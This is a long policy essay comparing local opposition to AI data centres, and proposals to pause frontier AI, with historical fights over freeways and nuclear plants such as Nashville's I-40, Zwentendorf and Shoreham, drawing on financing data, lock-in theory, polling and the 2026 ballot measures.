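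OpenAI and Anthropic do not have decades of profits from older businesses, so they depend more on investors and on the companies that rent them computing power. If investors lost confidence, these two would probably have to cut back before Google or Microsoft did.

### Which of this money opponents can reach

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Who loses if building stops | What opponents can do |
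|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Company boards | Shareholders | Very little |
| Loans and leases | Lenders and landlords, for future deals | Lenders, landlords and tenants | Make projects riskier to finance |
| Sales of shares | Investors | Shareholders | Use the risks that companies must disclose |
| State tax exemptions | State legislatures | Developers, and towns expecting jobs | Lobby and vote |
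| Grid costs in household bills | State utility regulators | Other electricity customers | Object when regulators set prices |

Opponents have the least influence over the largest source of funding. Nobody outside a company votes on its yearly budget, as Congress did on the Super Collider's. Shareholders can propose resolutions, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold a majority of the votes at those companies. But a company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks to investors. The nonprofits that sued in November quoted Anthropic's filing to the securities regulator, so disclosure can help opponents even if no investor sells a share because of it.

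Lenders worry more easily. Lichtenberg reported that Morgan Stanley told clients in August to treat political backlash as a cost to be "underwritten like land, power, or labor". Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $29 billion. If a developer borrowed the full amount and lenders responded to the backlash by charging one extra percentage point, it would pay an extra $290 million a year, which is only 1 per cent of the cost of the campus. That might matter to a small developer with thin margins, but it is unlikely to deter a company with large profits and a fear of falling behind.

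Voters have much more influence over state tax exemptions. Many states charge no sales tax on data centre equipment. If two-thirds of that $29 billion went on equipment that would otherwise be taxed at 6 per cent, the exemption would save the developer about $1.2 billion, and more each time it replaced the chips. Opponents can campaign to repeal an exemption without proving that any particular site is harmful. In August the governor of Texas told developers waiting for grid connections to disclose their public incentives, which gives campaigners information they can use.

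Still, $1.2 billion is about 4 per cent of the cost of the campus. Unless most states repealed their exemptions together, a subsidy that small is more likely to decide which state gets the data centre than whether it is built. The federal government's 90 per cent share of freeway costs was large enough to decide whether a freeway was built.

Household electricity bills are the closest parallel to the reactor fights. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a new data center campus and recovers $50 million a year from 2.5 million customers, or $20 each. If the developer leaves early, the customers may keep paying for equipment that nobody needs.

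Regulators can change who pays. On 31 July 2026 Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to make large new customers contribute to the cost of transmission equipment built just for them. The order does not cover other things a data centre may need, such as new power stations or a stronger grid further away. But on the figures above, it would move the $500 million from households to the developer.

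The $500 million is less than 2 per cent of the cost of a $29 billion campus, so it would hardly affect the developer. The campus's neighbours would have one less reason to object, so the rule might even make the campus easier to build. Something similar happened with Interstate 696, where residents got the plazas and noise walls they had fought for and the state got its road. People who mainly want fair bills should be pleased with such a rule, but people who want to slow AI would gain very little from it. A refusal to connect data centres at all would matter much more to them.

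### Could AI have something like the 1973 swap?

Congress could offer the swap because it already controlled the money. It had promised a certain sum for a road and could let the city spend that sum on something else. No government holds the $785 billion that companies plan to spend this year, so none can redirect it in the same way.

A narrower version could work for counties. A county that refuses a data centre gives up its tax payments, which can be large compared with a rural budget. If a state with 100 counties shared a campus's $40 million annual payment equally among them, each would get $400,000 a year, whether or not it was the host. A county could then refuse and lose almost nothing, as long as another county in the state accepted. The rule would also remove most of the reward for accepting, so more counties might refuse. Developers could still go to a state without such a rule.

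For AI companies, the nearest thing to a swap is probably putting their computers to another use. A half-built collider tunnel has few other uses, but the chips that train a new model can also answer questions for paying customers. If a law or an agreement postponed new training runs for six months, developers could use their data centres to run existing models, or rent out the capacity. They would lose some revenue from the delayed models, but would not have to abandon buildings or break leases. A pause on training would therefore cost investors much less than a pause on using data centres, though it might not help the people who live next to them.

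Compensating an AI company for pausing is harder because its main fear is losing ground to competitors. When a state refused a freeway, it lost mostly money, which Congress could replace. If OpenAI paused while Google continued, customers could move to Google's newer model, and renting out chips would not bring them back. A payment from Washington could cover six months of lost sales but not restore a lost lead.

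## Timing and lock-in

Opponents do better when they start early, at least among the conflicts in the Environmental Justice Atlas, and campaigners often conclude that they have to stop a project before construction. Yet voters and officials have rejected a finished reactor in Austria, a finished reactor on Long Island, and a freeway that San Francisco drivers had used for thirty years. AI developers have already built a great deal, so it matters what exactly becomes harder to stop with time.

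### Lock-in, sunk cost and momentum

Lock-in occurs when past choices have made changing course much harder than it once was. It is easy to confuse with sunk cost, which is money already spent that stopping would not recover.

Suppose a state has spent $60 million on a road, and finishing it would cost another $40 million. If the finished road would be worth $50 million, the state should finish it, even though it should never have started a $100 million road worth half that. If the road would be worth only $30 million, the state should stop. The $60 million is gone either way, so it is not a reason to continue, though officials often cite it as one. The case for finishing does grow stronger as construction goes on, because the remaining cost falls.

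Lock-in also includes what other people have built around a project. Once families have bought houses and rely on a freeway to commute from them, closing it costs much more than never opening it would have. Hughes's momentum is the push from people with money and careers at stake. It can exist before anyone has built anything, as it did with the American supersonic airliner.

In a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can arise by chance. Under increasing returns, a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it, because makers learn to build it better, more people gain the skills to work with it, and more suppliers support it.

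A simplified version of his model has two rival technologies, A and B. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 6, the other half have the reverse tastes, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each purchase of a technology raises its value to later buyers by 0.1. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer. Once B leads by more than 40 buyers, that lead outweighs the 4-point preference for A, so even people who prefer A choose B, and A never sells again. With these numbers, one technology wins after about 1,700 purchases on average, and which one wins depends on the order in which buyers happened to arrive.

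The model also shows that the subsidy needed to change course grows as more people buy B. Just after B has won, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade someone who prefers A to buy A. After another 1,000 people have bought B, the subsidy would have to exceed 100.

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists and offices were stuck with it because each had adapted to the other. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak, and that some of it came from the inventor of QWERTY's main rival. If they are right, people kept QWERTY because switching was never worth the trouble. Lock-in makes a choice hard to change, but it doesn't prove that the choice was bad.

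### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Meadows (1987) quotes an Austrian environmentalist who recalled this early ignorance about the country's only nuclear plant: "When Zwentendorf began, we didn't know anything."

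Collingridge advised governments to expect mistakes, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He also advised them to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply, which often means smaller units, shorter lead times and keeping an alternative available.

His dilemma applies best when people cannot know the effects in advance, but sometimes they can. Bo Lundberg was warning about sonic booms years before Boeing had a final design, and Nashville residents accurately predicted the damage from a freeway as soon as they learned its route. They learned it too late because officials had not told them.

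### Nashville, 1957 to 1968

Tennessee held its public hearing on Nashville's Interstates on 15 May 1957. The notices gave the wrong date, and *One Mile North* (Haynes 2020) finds that officials posted them only in post offices in white neighbourhoods. The next year, federal officials approved a route for Interstate 40 beside Jefferson Street in North Nashville, where most of the city's Black-owned businesses were.

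The state then waited until about 1965 to start buying land. In the meantime, officials told residents that the route might still change, and surveyors putting stakes in the ground told them there was "no cause for alarm". One church put off its building plans for years because nobody would say whether the road would take its land. It eventually bought another plot at a loss, and the road stopped just behind its old plot.

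In autumn 1967, as the state prepared to hire a builder, about 100 residents formed the I-40 Steering Committee and asked for a 90-day delay. The city council unanimously supported the request, but Alan Boyd, the US Transportation Secretary, refused it because the state already had the land and had cleared much of it. The committee sued on 26 October, five days before construction bids were due.

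The trial judge had "grave doubts" about the wisdom of the I-40 route through Nashville, but he declined to stop the road and criticised the residents for not suing earlier. In December the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed with him in *Nashville I-40 Steering Committee v. Ellington* (1968). The appeals judges called the notice of the hearing unsatisfactory and accepted that the road would do grave harm, but regretted that the residents had "waited so late".

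Haynes found in the justices' papers that three members of the Supreme Court voted to hear the case, one short of the four needed. A clerk had advised Justice William Douglas to refuse on grounds of laches, the doctrine that lets a court turn away people who waited unreasonably long to sue. Haynes objects that the state caused the delay by misleading residents and then used it to win.

The appeals judges disagreed, noting that newspapers had printed maps of the route since 1957 and that some of the plaintiffs admitted knowing roughly where it would go. Haynes answers that one of those maps was incomplete and that people had little reason to trust it while officials kept saying nothing was final.

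The money already spent also counted against the residents, although the state could have recovered more of it than it implied. By the time of the trial, the state had spent about $10 million on engineering and some 1,100 parcels of land, and had only 25 parcels left to buy. The state's highway commissioner put the consulting engineers' fees at about $360,000, so nearly all of the rest had gone on land, which the committee's lawyers pointed out the state could resell or reuse. The appeals judges quoted an earlier ruling that called such resales unrealistic and warned of more than two years' delay. The state would have lost money on the 1,100 half-cleared plots, but far less than $10 million.

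The state awarded the contract almost immediately after the Supreme Court declined the case. The road destroyed more than 620 homes and cut off fifty local streets. Boyd later wrote to the committee's director that a different route might have been better. The case led to a federal policy that no highway could be approved on the basis of a hearing more than five years old, which would have helped North Nashville if it had existed in 1967.

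Nashville is good evidence for opposing a project early, but timing doesn't fully explain the opponents' defeat there. In Memphis, the government gave up its route for the same Interstate even after contractors had cleared homes for it, because the law protecting parks gave opponents a legal case that those in North Nashville lacked.

### Zwentendorf

Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, was supposed to be the first of six Austrian nuclear plants. Construction began in 1970 according to Meadows, or 1971 according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, and finished in 1978. The plant cost 8 billion schillings, roughly a billion dollars in 1987 money.

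On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent said no, a margin of some 30,000 out of more than three million votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if it lost, so some of his opponents probably voted against him more than against the reactor. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month. The accident at Three Mile Island, less than five months after the vote, made a reversal much harder to propose.

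Austria gave up all six of its planned nuclear plants when it refused to open the finished one at Zwentendorf. When Meadows wrote in 1987, the plant was still idle, and the most popular plan was to make it a museum of obsolete technology. Austria replaced part of its planned output with a coal-fired station nearby, so giving up nuclear power did not end the pollution from generating electricity.

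### Shoreham

When the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, in 1965, it expected to pay $65–75 million and open it in 1973. It finished the plant in 1984, and the cost eventually reached $5–6 billion.

After Three Mile Island, federal rules required nuclear operators to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. Anyone leaving Long Island by road has to go through New York City. In February 1983, Suffolk County's legislators voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any plan the plant's operator put forward. By refusing to take part in the planning, the county and state gained something close to a veto over a plant that only federal officials could license.

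That veto did not last. In October 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped the requirement for local participation, and the state then tried harder to close the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant* reported that a licensing board accepted the company's "realism" argument that officials would help in a real accident whatever they said beforehand. In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power.

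By then the company had agreed not to use the licence. Under a settlement signed on 28 February 1989, it would sell the plant to the state for $1 and receive annual increases in electricity rates for a decade (the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*). Richard Kessel, who led the state authority that took over the plant, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially without this deal. The refusal to plan an evacuation had kept Shoreham closed long enough for the state to buy it, and customers paid most of the cost.

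The company had tested the Shoreham reactor between 1985 and 1987. The NRC calculated that the testing was equivalent to about two days at full power, but it made parts of the plant radioactive, and taking the plant apart cost $186 million.

### The Embarcadero Freeway

San Francisco's supervisors rejected several planned freeways in 1959, but the Embarcadero Freeway had just opened along the waterfront and stayed. In 1985 the supervisors voted to demolish it, but the city's voters rejected the plan the next year, mostly because they worried about traffic.

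The Loma Prieta earthquake damaged the Embarcadero Freeway in October 1989, and the state closed it. A similar double-decked road in Oakland had collapsed in the earthquake, killing 42 people. Chinatown merchants wanted the Embarcadero repaired because it brought them customers, but in 1990 the supervisors narrowly chose to remove it. Demolition began early the next year, after drivers had managed without the freeway for more than a year.

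Before the earthquake, removing the freeway meant giving up a working road that cost almost nothing to keep. The earthquake left it unusable, so keeping it meant paying for repairs. Other cities have also taken down freeways when an old structure needed expensive work.

### What the exceptions had in common

In all three cases, few people depended on the project when it was rejected. Austrians had never received electricity from Zwentendorf, Long Island had gone for years without power from Shoreham, and San Francisco's drivers had already found other routes. Each project also needed one more decision before it could run: a referendum, an operating licence, or a repair. The money spent didn't prevent rejection, but somebody had to absorb the loss.

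These three cases were chosen because opponents won, so they don't show how often opponents win. Most reactors that companies finished despite protests went on to operate. The closest comparison with Shoreham is Seabrook in New Hampshire. Massachusetts, whose border was a few miles from the plant, also refused to take part in evacuation planning, and federal regulators got round the refusal in the same way. But New Hampshire's government wanted the plant, and Massachusetts could not offer the plant's owners a deal on electricity rates. Seabrook received its licence in 1990.

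Whether people depend on a project therefore matters more than whether it is finished. It is hard to close something that people use every day, but a finished plant that nobody uses yet may still be refused. Low dependence isn't enough, though, because someone with the power to refuse a project must also want to. Nobody depended on Nashville's freeway before it was built, and it was built anyway.

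### Five clocks for AI

Frontier AI has no single point after which stopping becomes impossible, because its parts last for different lengths of time:

| What has built up | How long it lasts | Could people still stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power contracts | Decades | Yes, but somebody bears a large loss |
| Chips | About five or six years | Yes, and the stock shrinks if nobody replaces them |
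| Trained models | Indefinitely | Yes if the owner keeps them private; no once the weights are public |
| Methods and know-how | Indefinitely if published; skills fade without practice | Only work that nobody has published or done yet |
| Users and firms that rely on AI | As long as they keep using it | New models, yes; existing ones, with more difficulty each year |

#### Buildings and power

A data centre building can last for decades, and developers often sign electricity contracts for 15 or 20 years. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would reopen it.

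*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The group's estimate of the building cost for late 2025 was $29 billion. To recover its money in five years, ignoring interest, a developer would need to expect revenue of about $8.5 billion a year before building. Once the site is built, revenue could fall by almost 90 per cent, to $0.9 billion a year, before the owner would do better to switch it off. In practice the owner would stop sooner, because it could move or sell the servers, which make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning the site.

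Low prices or disappointing sales are therefore unlikely to close finished or nearly finished data centres. A government could still close them, as Austria did with its reactor. Officials can find the buildings and the law can forbid particular uses, so the argument would be about who pays. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company spending that much has strong reasons to resist any delay to its next product.

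#### Chips

The big cloud companies spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. Replacing chips therefore regularly raises the kind of decision San Francisco faced after the earthquake, since a developer has to spend heavily again just to maintain its existing computing capacity. A government that controlled chip sales would get a new chance to refuse them every few years.

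Stopping sales would end growth quickly but shrink the existing stock slowly. If the world's stock of chips had doubled every year and each chip lasted five years, about half the stock would be less than a year old, and only about a tenth would reach that five-year limit in the two years after sales stopped. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity has recently grown even faster, by 2.6 times in a year, which makes the stock younger still. Owners normally retire chips when newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so without newer ones they would probably keep their chips longer.

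#### Trained models

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that keeps the file on its own computers and sells access over the internet can withdraw the model in hours, as Anthropic did in June.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, it can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone who has downloaded the file can change it, remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. The developer can delete its own copy and a court can order websites to do the same, but neither can find every private copy. In early 2023, Meta planned to share its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. Somebody posted it publicly within about a week, and it kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove it.

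Developers' loss of control over the models they publish matters more as those models improve. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai can no longer withdraw that ability. Governments could still make misuse harder by controlling chips, since running a very large model for many users takes many chips.

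While an ability exists only in closed models, people who want to restrict it have a limited time to act. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a wider gap for some skills, at six to seven months in cyber security and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones.

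Developers can train their models on public questions, so the private tests are probably more reliable, and eight to ten months may be the more accurate estimate.

On these figures, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will probably appear in a downloadable one between May and November. After that, restricting the closed model will not keep the ability from anyone with enough chips to run the downloadable one. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

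The price of using a given level of ability is falling too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

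The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75 times a year, and the fall slows to 4.7 times a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in real work. A reader added that investors cover some of the companies' losses, so prices may understate the true cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall, of five to ten times a year, and cites earlier estimates from about 3 to 1,000 times, depending on the test.

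Even if prices fell only fivefold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years. A limit on computing power therefore does less each year to keep people from using abilities that AI models already have. It has more effect on abilities that no model has yet, because the first developers to reach them still need enormous amounts of computing power.

Open release can reduce lock-in too, because a firm that runs its own copy doesn't depend on one supplier's prices or survival. It also lets outside researchers examine the model for faults. But Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which favours selling access first and publishing the model later, if at all.

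#### Methods and know-how

Researchers have published many of the methods behind frontier models, and no government can make those methods secret again after thousands of people have read the papers. Staff also take methods with them when they move between companies.

Some knowledge fades when work stops. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that people learn by doing, and that the world would partly lose the skill if it stopped designing them. Training a frontier model probably involves similar judgement, for instance about which experiments to scale up. If developers stopped for ten years, their successors would have to relearn some of it.

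Current AI models can explain published methods and write much of the code for training new models, so a downloaded model preserves some of the know-how even if the people who built it retire. A government can still prevent future discoveries by restricting large experiments, or slow the spread of discoveries by keeping them secret.

#### Users and firms

Dependence on AI grows in the way Arthur described. Firms write software around the models, train staff to use them and stop hiring people to do the work by hand. Each step makes adoption easier for the next customer and later withdrawal more expensive.

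So far, customers depend more on having some model than on having a particular one. When Fable went offline for 19 days in June, its users could turn to competitors or to Anthropic's older models. An order withdrawing every model at once would be far more disruptive, and the disruption would grow each year as firms lost the staff and habits they had before adopting AI.

If new models were halted, these users could keep the ones they have and would lose only the improvements they had been expecting, much as Austrians lost electricity they had never used. The companies selling the models would lose more, because they are spending in the expectation that better versions will bring in more money.

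## Visible local harm and distant risk

The danger that some people hope to avert by halting new AI models is hard to see, whereas freeway opponents could find their own street on the engineers' map.

### Concentrated and diffuse harm

Concentrated harm falls heavily on a few people who know they will be affected. A family whose house lies on a freeway's route can see from the map that it will lose its home, and which neighbours will lose theirs. Diffuse harm is smaller for each person or less certain, and it reaches so many people that none of them has a special reason to act. If a technology added one in a million to every American's chance of dying this year, it would kill about 340 people on average. Nobody could know in advance which people would die, and few would attend a hearing about it.

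A freeway's benefits were also spread across many people. Commuters who stood to save five minutes a day seldom came to hearings to defend the road, which helped its opponents.

People may stay at home even when they have a lot to lose. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains that when a large group would gain from something, each member benefits whether or not they helped, and one person's help hardly changes the odds of success. Someone who believes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly has an enormous stake in preventing that, but one more protester would barely change that chance. Neighbours on a freeway route are also tempted to leave the work to others, but there are fewer of them and they notice who doesn't turn up.

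American law on standing adds to the difference. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, particular to that person, and either happening or imminent. A family about to lose its house can do that easily. A person who fears harm from a future AI system faces the same risk as everyone else and can't say when the harm would come. The nonprofits suing AI developers in California must meet a similar requirement under state law.

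Campaigners can sometimes make a diffuse harm look concentrated. Opponents of the supersonic airliner did it by sending newspapers maps of the "bang zones".

### Twenty communities with a reason to protest

Even concentrated harm often produces little opposition. Between 2006 and 2011 the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where someone had proposed a large energy project. To avoid selecting on the outcome, they chose communities that faced a risk, whether or not residents had protested. Each project was hazardous enough that federal law required a formal environmental review.

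*Putting Social Movements in their Place* describes the overall level of opposition as very low. McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* reports only one opposition movement in the 20 communities, which was tame and short-lived. Residents held 28 protests, 24 of them in that one community. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs and spending.

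The count depends on what qualifies as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, an article by Boudet and Rachel Wright, finds movements in 10 of 20 such communities, evidently by a looser standard. Wright and Boudet scored each community on several conditions and looked for combinations that went with protest. According to *What Makes People Mobilize*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, people were more likely to organise if the area had no industry of the same kind and if they had fought a similar project before. Money and sympathetic politicians helped but did not explain the pattern alone. Because the method tests many combinations on only 20 cases, some of the pattern could be luck.

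McAdam argues that the objective size of a risk predicts little about whether people will oppose a project. They have to come to see the project as a threat to them, and they usually need an existing group to act through, such as the Black churches the civil rights movement used.

Both of Wright and Boudet's conditions suggest that data centres should provoke more opposition now than they once did. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a Pew Research Center finding that about 87 per cent of existing data centres are in urban areas, but two-thirds of the planned ones are in rural areas. Many developers are so approaching people who have never lived beside one. Residents also have less to gain than they would from other industries. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who described "a $3 billion box that creates maybe 30 jobs". By contrast, Contexts' *Frack Yes* describes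 a rural Pennsylvania community where residents worked quietly in favour of gas drilling.

### The coalition in Washington

The opponents of Washington's freeways had little else in common. One road would have run through Brookland, a racially mixed, middle-class district in the north-east of the city, and others would have crossed poorer Black neighbourhoods. The Emergency Committee on the Transportation Crisis, formed in the mid-1960s, opposed all of them. Reginald Booker, a Black activist, chaired it, and Sammie Abbott, a commercial artist from the suburb of Takoma Park, produced much of its publicity. In its best-known slogan, the committee attacked "white men's roads through black men's homes".

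Peter Craig, a lawyer from the well-off white district of Cleveland Park, worked on the lawsuits. The D.C. Federation of Civic Associations, which mostly represented Black neighbourhood groups, was the lead plaintiff in the case that blocked the bridge and several roads in 1968.

Some members of this coalition were defending their homes, while others cared more about parks or the planned subway. They could work together because they all opposed the freeway itself, not just its route. Moving the road would have satisfied one neighbourhood at the expense of another, as happened in Miami when Interstate 95 went through Overtown instead of along the railway.

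### What opponents of data centres object to

The opposition to data centres is similarly mixed. In January 2026 the NAACP held a "Stop Dirty Data" conference in Washington, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was promoting local governments' power to refuse data centres, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) lists suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan among the protesters. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years before most of these protesters joined.

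In March, 71 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they opposed building an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a nuclear power station there. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* adds that nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. In April Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) published most of the figures. The last one comes from the blogger Andy Masley, and people could give more than one reason:

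| Reason for opposing a local data centre | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of local resources, such as water and energy | 50% |
| Quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Other economic effects | 14% |
| Generally negative view of AI | 14% |
| A specific concern about AI | 13% |

Levels of opposition to data centres vary widely between polls, but the complaints are much the same. Researchers at Harvard and MIT found about 40 per cent in favour of a data centre in their area and 32 per cent against, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Two-thirds of respondents expected higher electricity prices, but worries about the community's quality of life mattered twice as much to their views.

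Campaigners also complain of secrecy, which is not among Gallup's categories. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, object to deals that local officials and developers make under non-disclosure agreements. They cite an attendee who reported that speakers at a 2025 industry conference suggested using shell companies to avoid scrutiny and buying off the nearest neighbours.

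City governments give similar reasons. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that a draft law in Memphis lists electricity, backup generators, cooling water, traffic, vibration and air quality. Such lists are weak evidence of what residents feel. Cities regulate land and buildings, so a councillor who feared superintelligence would probably still have to cite local effects such as noise.

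### How much of it is about AI

Between 14 and 27 per cent of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how much Gallup's two AI categories overlap. This includes every complaint about AI, so the share who cited fear of a catastrophe must be smaller.

Masley argues from this and other polls that people mostly oppose data centres because of what they believe about data centres. He worries about advanced AI himself and says he would have found the opposite answer more satisfying. Most Americans like Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Amazon's warehouses are popular, which is odd if people are trying to hit back at big technology companies. Views on local data centres also changed quickly while views on AI did not. In August 2025 registered voters polled by the news site Heatmap were evenly split on a local data centre, and by the following May only 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent against.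 The share of Americans who are more worried than excited about AI hardly changed over that period.

Other research links opposition to data centres more closely to AI. The consultancy Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that physical effects can't be the real objection, because data centres have become less popular than coal plants. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the land-use fights a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

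Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reported that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre. This popular statistic alone does not show how living near one affects people's views. If about 8 per cent of supporters also live near one, it makes no difference. And a person with no data centre nearby may still oppose one for entirely local reasons, such as not wanting one built in their area.

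The surveys can be reconciled, because someone who distrusts AI may be quicker to believe that a data centre will drain the river, and would then give water as the reason. Anger about bills could also turn people against AI. Masley notes that people respond worse to an "AI data center" than to an ordinary one in polls, which suggests that AI itself affects their opinion, though they may also assume that AI data centres are bigger. His point about timing is weaker than it looks, because steady distrust of AI could start to affect people's views of data centres once they learned what the buildings were for.

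Some politicians do connect local grievances with larger fears about AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill for a national moratorium on new data centres, he warned that people could lose control of the planet to superintelligent AI. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* quotes the warning.

### The 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 out of 47 by Ballotpedia's count. Two more votes in Arkansas and one in North Dakota were due in December.

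*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the 40 results. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They also defeated 13 proposals that would have helped data centres, including four attempts to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 were non-binding advisory questions.

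Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The group Conserve Ohio helped many communities there draft theirs. Nick Owens, a lawyer with the group, praised people for "putting partisan differences aside" (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

The places that voted were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has shown interest or residents have collected signatures, so the sample leaves out places where nobody minded, just as most studies of protest leave out quiet communities. Still, voters almost never sided with the developers.

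The binding measures regulate buildings and land, not AI models. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over half a million gallons of water a day. Voters in Perry, Ohio, asked only for better terms. Developers of very large data centres who want certain tax breaks there must give the community financial guarantees.

### Polls on the pace of AI

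Most Americans also say they would accept slower AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if development slowed. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never exist, and only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development to continue. The institute campaigns for restraint and chose the wording, but its result is consistent with Gallup's.

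People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without having to act on it. Even strong local opinion produces uneven results. Texans and Michiganders support a state ban on data centres at similar rates, but researchers at Caltech found bans in one Texas county and 12 Michigan counties. Texas law gives counties almost no power over zoning, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

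Americans have become more negative about data centres, although many remain unsure or know little about them (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). In NBC's November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. NBC combined the two, so it is impossible to tell from the poll how many of those voters were thinking of their electricity bills.

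### Whether better terms would end the opposition

Taylor and Levin think local fights are the practical way to gain some control over AI. Ordinary people can't attend OpenAI's board meetings, but they can fill a county hearing, and a developer that needs a permit has to listen. Taylor told Democracy Now!, in *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, that data centres are "local chokepoints" and that nobody gets democratic control without leverage. The strategy doesn't require everyone to fear superintelligence. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* makes a similar case to readers who do fear it, and recommends an alliance with data centre opponents even to those who doubt that a moratorium is good policy.

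The main reply is that developers can give the neighbours what they want and keep building. In a discussion of *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard"), a critic predicted that AI companies would simply pay more. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, less than 1 per cent of the $29 billion that a one-gigawatt campus costs.

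If the rebate won over half of the non-supporters, support would rise from under a fifth of residents to nearly three-fifths. But 22 per cent of non-supporters said they would need more than $1 million, and a determined minority can still file lawsuits and collect signatures. The question was also hypothetical, and people often behave differently when offered real money.

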